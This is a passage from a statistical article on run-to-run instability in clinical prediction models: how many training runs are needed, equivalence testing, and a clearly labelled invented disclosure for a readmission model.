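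Researchers built a regression on 1,231 heart-attack patients from one region of the GUSTO-I trial and tested it on 1,717 from another. They then drew 5,000 plausible sets of weights for the regression and tested each set on the same 1,717 patients. The model's share of the variance, $M^2$, was 12% for the Brier score (the average squared error of the estimates), 36% for the AUC and 78% for the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. The usual 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.91 to 1.34, but including the model's uncertainty widened it to 0.67 to 1.58.

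Even an unlimited number of test patients would reduce the half-width of the interval for that slope only from 0.46 to 0.41. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend reporting the total variance and both shares for every performance measure. Their example covers only sampling variation in development, because a regression of this kind has no seed. For a neural network, $\sigma_M^2$ would combine variation from the seed and the patient sample, and a developer would need the grid of bootstrap samples and seeds to separate them.

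Sadatsafavi and colleagues also warn hospitals and guideline committees that performance may swing widely when someone redevelops a model. The same runs can forecast changes in individual patients' recommendations. The developer reports the share of test patients whose recommendation changes when only the seed changes, and the share when the training patients change too. After an update, the hospital can compare the actual share of changed recommendations with these two figures.

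### How many runs are enough

Suppose a developer trains a model $n$ times and finds a standard deviation of $s$. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.

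Finding unstable patients is a different problem. If 5% of runs would give a patient a different recommendation from the rest, the chance of seeing at least one such run among $n$ is $1-0.95^n$. To make that chance 95%, a developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

which means 59 runs.

| Training runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Chance of seeing a recommendation that 5% of runs give |
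|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 64% |
| 59 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.9 to 1.2 | 99% |

Lee and colleagues estimated the AUC's standard deviation as 0.019 from five runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.011 to 0.055. If training occasionally fails, the results aren't normally distributed, and even this range is too narrow.

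Reporting the range of a patient's estimates also takes many runs. On average, the range from the lowest to the highest of $n$ estimates contains a share $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the estimates from all the runs the developer could have made. That average share is 82% with ten runs and reaches 95% with 39.

Averages over many patients need fewer runs than results for individual patients. Two runs are enough for a first look at the average flip rate, but a single pair can mislead, because the second run may put everybody's estimates slightly higher and move many patients across the threshold together. Ten runs give 45 pairs and a much better idea of the typical flip rate. A reasonable minimum is ten runs for averages and about 60 for finding individual patients whose recommendation seldom changes. For a small network on tabular data, a developer may as well do 100.

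Comparing two methods can take even more runs. *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies* describes a study of retinal photographs with three seeds per method. The researchers skipped significance tests across seeds because three paired results can never give a p-value below 0.05 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The smallest possible two-sided p-value for $n$ seeds is $2/2^n$, which is 0.25 for three seeds and first drops below 0.05 at six.

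Miller and Blume's last question, whether a more stable alternative predicts about as well, calls for evidence that two methods are equal, not just a failure to find a difference, which is the usual result of a very small study. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, choose a margin $\delta$ in advance and declare two methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. In their case study, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of showing that the AUCs were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

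The standard large-sample formula for this test, when the methods really are equal, is

$$n = \frac{2(1.645+1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each. With Lee and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.019 and a margin of 0.01, $n$ is 62. A larger test set wouldn't remove the need for these runs.

The developer does not know $\sigma$ at the start. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many the comparison needs. Because that number depends on the square of $\sigma$, an unlucky five-run pilot that underestimates $\sigma$ by a factor of 2.9 will lead the developer to plan for about an eighth of the runs required. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance, instead of the estimate itself, greatly reduces this problem.

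### Models that are too large to retrain often

A developer who is still choosing settings can run each candidate twice and pool the differences. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports an experiment on small language models with 16 configurations, 15 of which had two runs each and one of which had five. If $s^2$ is the variance of the five runs and $\delta_c$ is the difference between the two runs of configuration $c$, the pooled variance is

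$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{4s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \delta_c^2}{19}$$

This estimate is about as precise as one from 20 runs of a single configuration, and most of the runs were needed anyway to compare the configurations. The estimate assumes that the seed matters equally in every configuration, which two runs of each can't establish. A clinical developer should be wary of pooling runs that differ in settings that directly affect randomness, such as the dropout rate.

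Another method needs no retraining. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes how to make many variants of one trained network by randomly switching off parts of it, with the amount of dropout chosen so that the variants perform nearly as well as the original. These variants are used in place of separately trained models. The method was 20 to 5,000 times faster than retraining and other existing methods.

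The method differs from a test of seed sensitivity because it tries to explore every network that performs nearly as well, including some that no training run would produce. The paper points out that any finite collection of models understates the disagreement across that full set, while ordinary dropout overstates it by including bad models, since it doesn't check performance. All the variants also come from one trained network, so they may resemble it more than a new run would. A developer could check this by retraining the network two or three times and comparing the spread with that of the variants.

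If a developer repeats only the adaptation of a large pretrained model, the disclosure should list pretraining as fixed, because the reported spread excludes any variation between pretraining runs.

### A disclosure for an invented readmission model

The following disclosure is invented. The model doesn't exist, and the figures only illustrate what a developer could fit on a page.

| Item | Entry |
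|---|---|
| Model | Neural network with two hidden layers; estimates the risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge |
| Use | A nurse phones every patient at 20% or above; the ten highest-risk patients each week get a home visit |
| Data | 24,000 discharges for training and validation; 6,000 later discharges for testing, with 900 readmissions |
| Seed experiment | 21 runs; only the seed varied |
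| Sampling experiment | 200 bootstrap samples, one run each with a new seed; settings not retuned |
| Failed runs | 1 of 21 in the seed experiment, 0 of 200 in the sampling experiment; failure means a validation AUC below 0.65, a limit set in advance |
| Choice of released model | Lowest validation loss among the 20 successful seed runs |
| AUC across seeds | Mean 0.742, standard deviation 0.004, range 0.734 to 0.749; released model 0.744 |
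| Calibration slope across seeds | Mean 0.97, standard deviation 0.04, range 0.90 to 1.05; released model 0.99 |
| Test patients at 20% or above | 1,300 with the released model; 1,210 to 1,390 across seeds |
| Average flip rate at 20% | 0.04 for a new seed; 0.09 for a new sample and seed |
| Weekly list of ten | Two runs share 8.6 names on average for a new seed; 7.2 for a new sample and seed |
| Least stable subgroup | Dialysis patients: among those with estimates of 15% to 25%, interval width 24 points for a new sample and seed, against 15 points for all patients in that range |
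| Alternative considered | Logistic regression with a deterministic solver: AUC 0.738; average flip rate 0 for a new seed and 0.05 for a new sample |
| Next update | In 12 months; expect 4% to 9% of phone-call recommendations to change even if patients and methods stay the same |

The second half of the page gives the results by risk band. The width for each band approximates the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's estimates, averaged over the patients in the band. It is calculated as 3.9 times the standard deviation of each patient's estimates, because 20 runs are too few to measure that range directly.

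| Released model's estimate | Test patients | Width, new seed | Width, new sample and seed | Flip rate, new seed | Flip rate, new sample and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2,500 | 3 points | 6 points | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10–15% | 1,400 | 5 points | 11 points | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 15–20% | 800 | 7 points | 14 points | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 20–25% | 500 | 8 points | 17 points | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 25–40% | 550 | 10 points | 21 points | 0.01 | 0.10 |
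| 40% or above | 250 | 12 points | 25 points | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A reviewer for a journal or regulator would probably start with how the developer chose the model. The selection rule used validation data, so the test AUC of 0.744 wasn't picked as the best of several test results. The lack of retuning ("settings not retuned") is a weakness, because the widths for a new sample are probably too small. The reviewer could ask for a smaller experiment that includes tuning.

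The network's mean AUC is only 0.004 higher than the logistic regression's. With 20 runs, that difference is unlikely to come from the choice of random seeds, but it is a small gain for a model whose recommendations change almost twice as often when it is trained on different patients. The reviewer could reasonably ask the developer to justify using the network.

A hospital committee would care more about staffing and patients. Another seed could change the number of phone calls by about 7% in either direction, which the nurses can handle. The home visits are more of a concern because a new seed would replace between one and two of the ten names each week. The committee could let nurses swap patients near the bottom of the list when they have relevant information that the model lacks.

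The table suggests that asking for an ensemble wouldn't help much, because the seed accounts for only about a quarter of the total variance. Averaging ten networks would narrow the total spread by roughly a tenth. More training data would help more, especially for dialysis patients. Until more data is available, the committee could tell the kidney unit not to rely on the model for borderline cases.

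The committee should keep the page for the next update, when the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients. Chance could explain a change in 6% of recommendations, but a change in 15% probably has another cause, such as a difference in how a predictor is recorded, and the hospital should get an explanation before switching.

**A clinician** needs only the row for their patient. An estimate of 8% is safely below the threshold. An estimate of 18% is also below it, but the typical range for such patients is about 11% to 25%, so a nurse who knows that the patient lives alone and has just changed medicines has good reason to phone anyway. At 45%, nearly every version of the model would recommend the call, but the clinician still shouldn't present the figure to the patient as exact, because the range is about 25 points wide.

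### Why there is no single acceptable limit

Whether a flip rate of 0.09 is acceptable depends first on what happens to the patients whose recommendation flips. A nurse's call takes a few minutes and does little harm. If the hospital used the same estimates to decide who could go home a day early, that flip rate would be much more worrying, because a wrong decision could endanger a patient.

The distance between a patient's true risk and the threshold also matters. By the formula from the prostate biopsy example, with a threshold of 20%, a missed call does more than 12 times as much harm to a patient with a true risk of 45% as to one with a true risk of 22%. A hospital could therefore tolerate frequent flips near 20% and still object to rare ones at 45%, and a single limit on the average flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

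Riley and Collins make a similar point about patients who have had a blood clot in a vein. Estimated risks of recurrence between about 3% and 20% might lead to action, such as staying on anticoagulants, so some instability in estimates above 50% might be acceptable because it is unlikely to change treatment. They add that thresholds differ between patients and settings, and that checking only a narrow range gives an incomplete picture.

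Whether a model is acceptable can also depend on how its estimates will be used. In the heart-attack example, Sadatsafavi and colleagues think that people who want to tell patients their risk might hold off adopting the model because its calibration is too uncertain, while those who want it only for treatment recommendations at a 10% threshold might adopt it. At that threshold, the 95% interval for the model's net benefit over the better of treating everyone and treating no one stays above zero, even with the model's own uncertainty included.

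Lopez-Martinez and colleagues list three other considerations: how many patients the service can help, which groups end up on the care manager's list, and how often the developer retrains the model. Monthly retraining may keep moving patients on and off the list for no medical reason, which disrupts their care. Keeping the same model for five years avoids this, but a patient ranked too low because of an unlucky random seed in training may keep missing out on the service for as long as the hospital uses the model.
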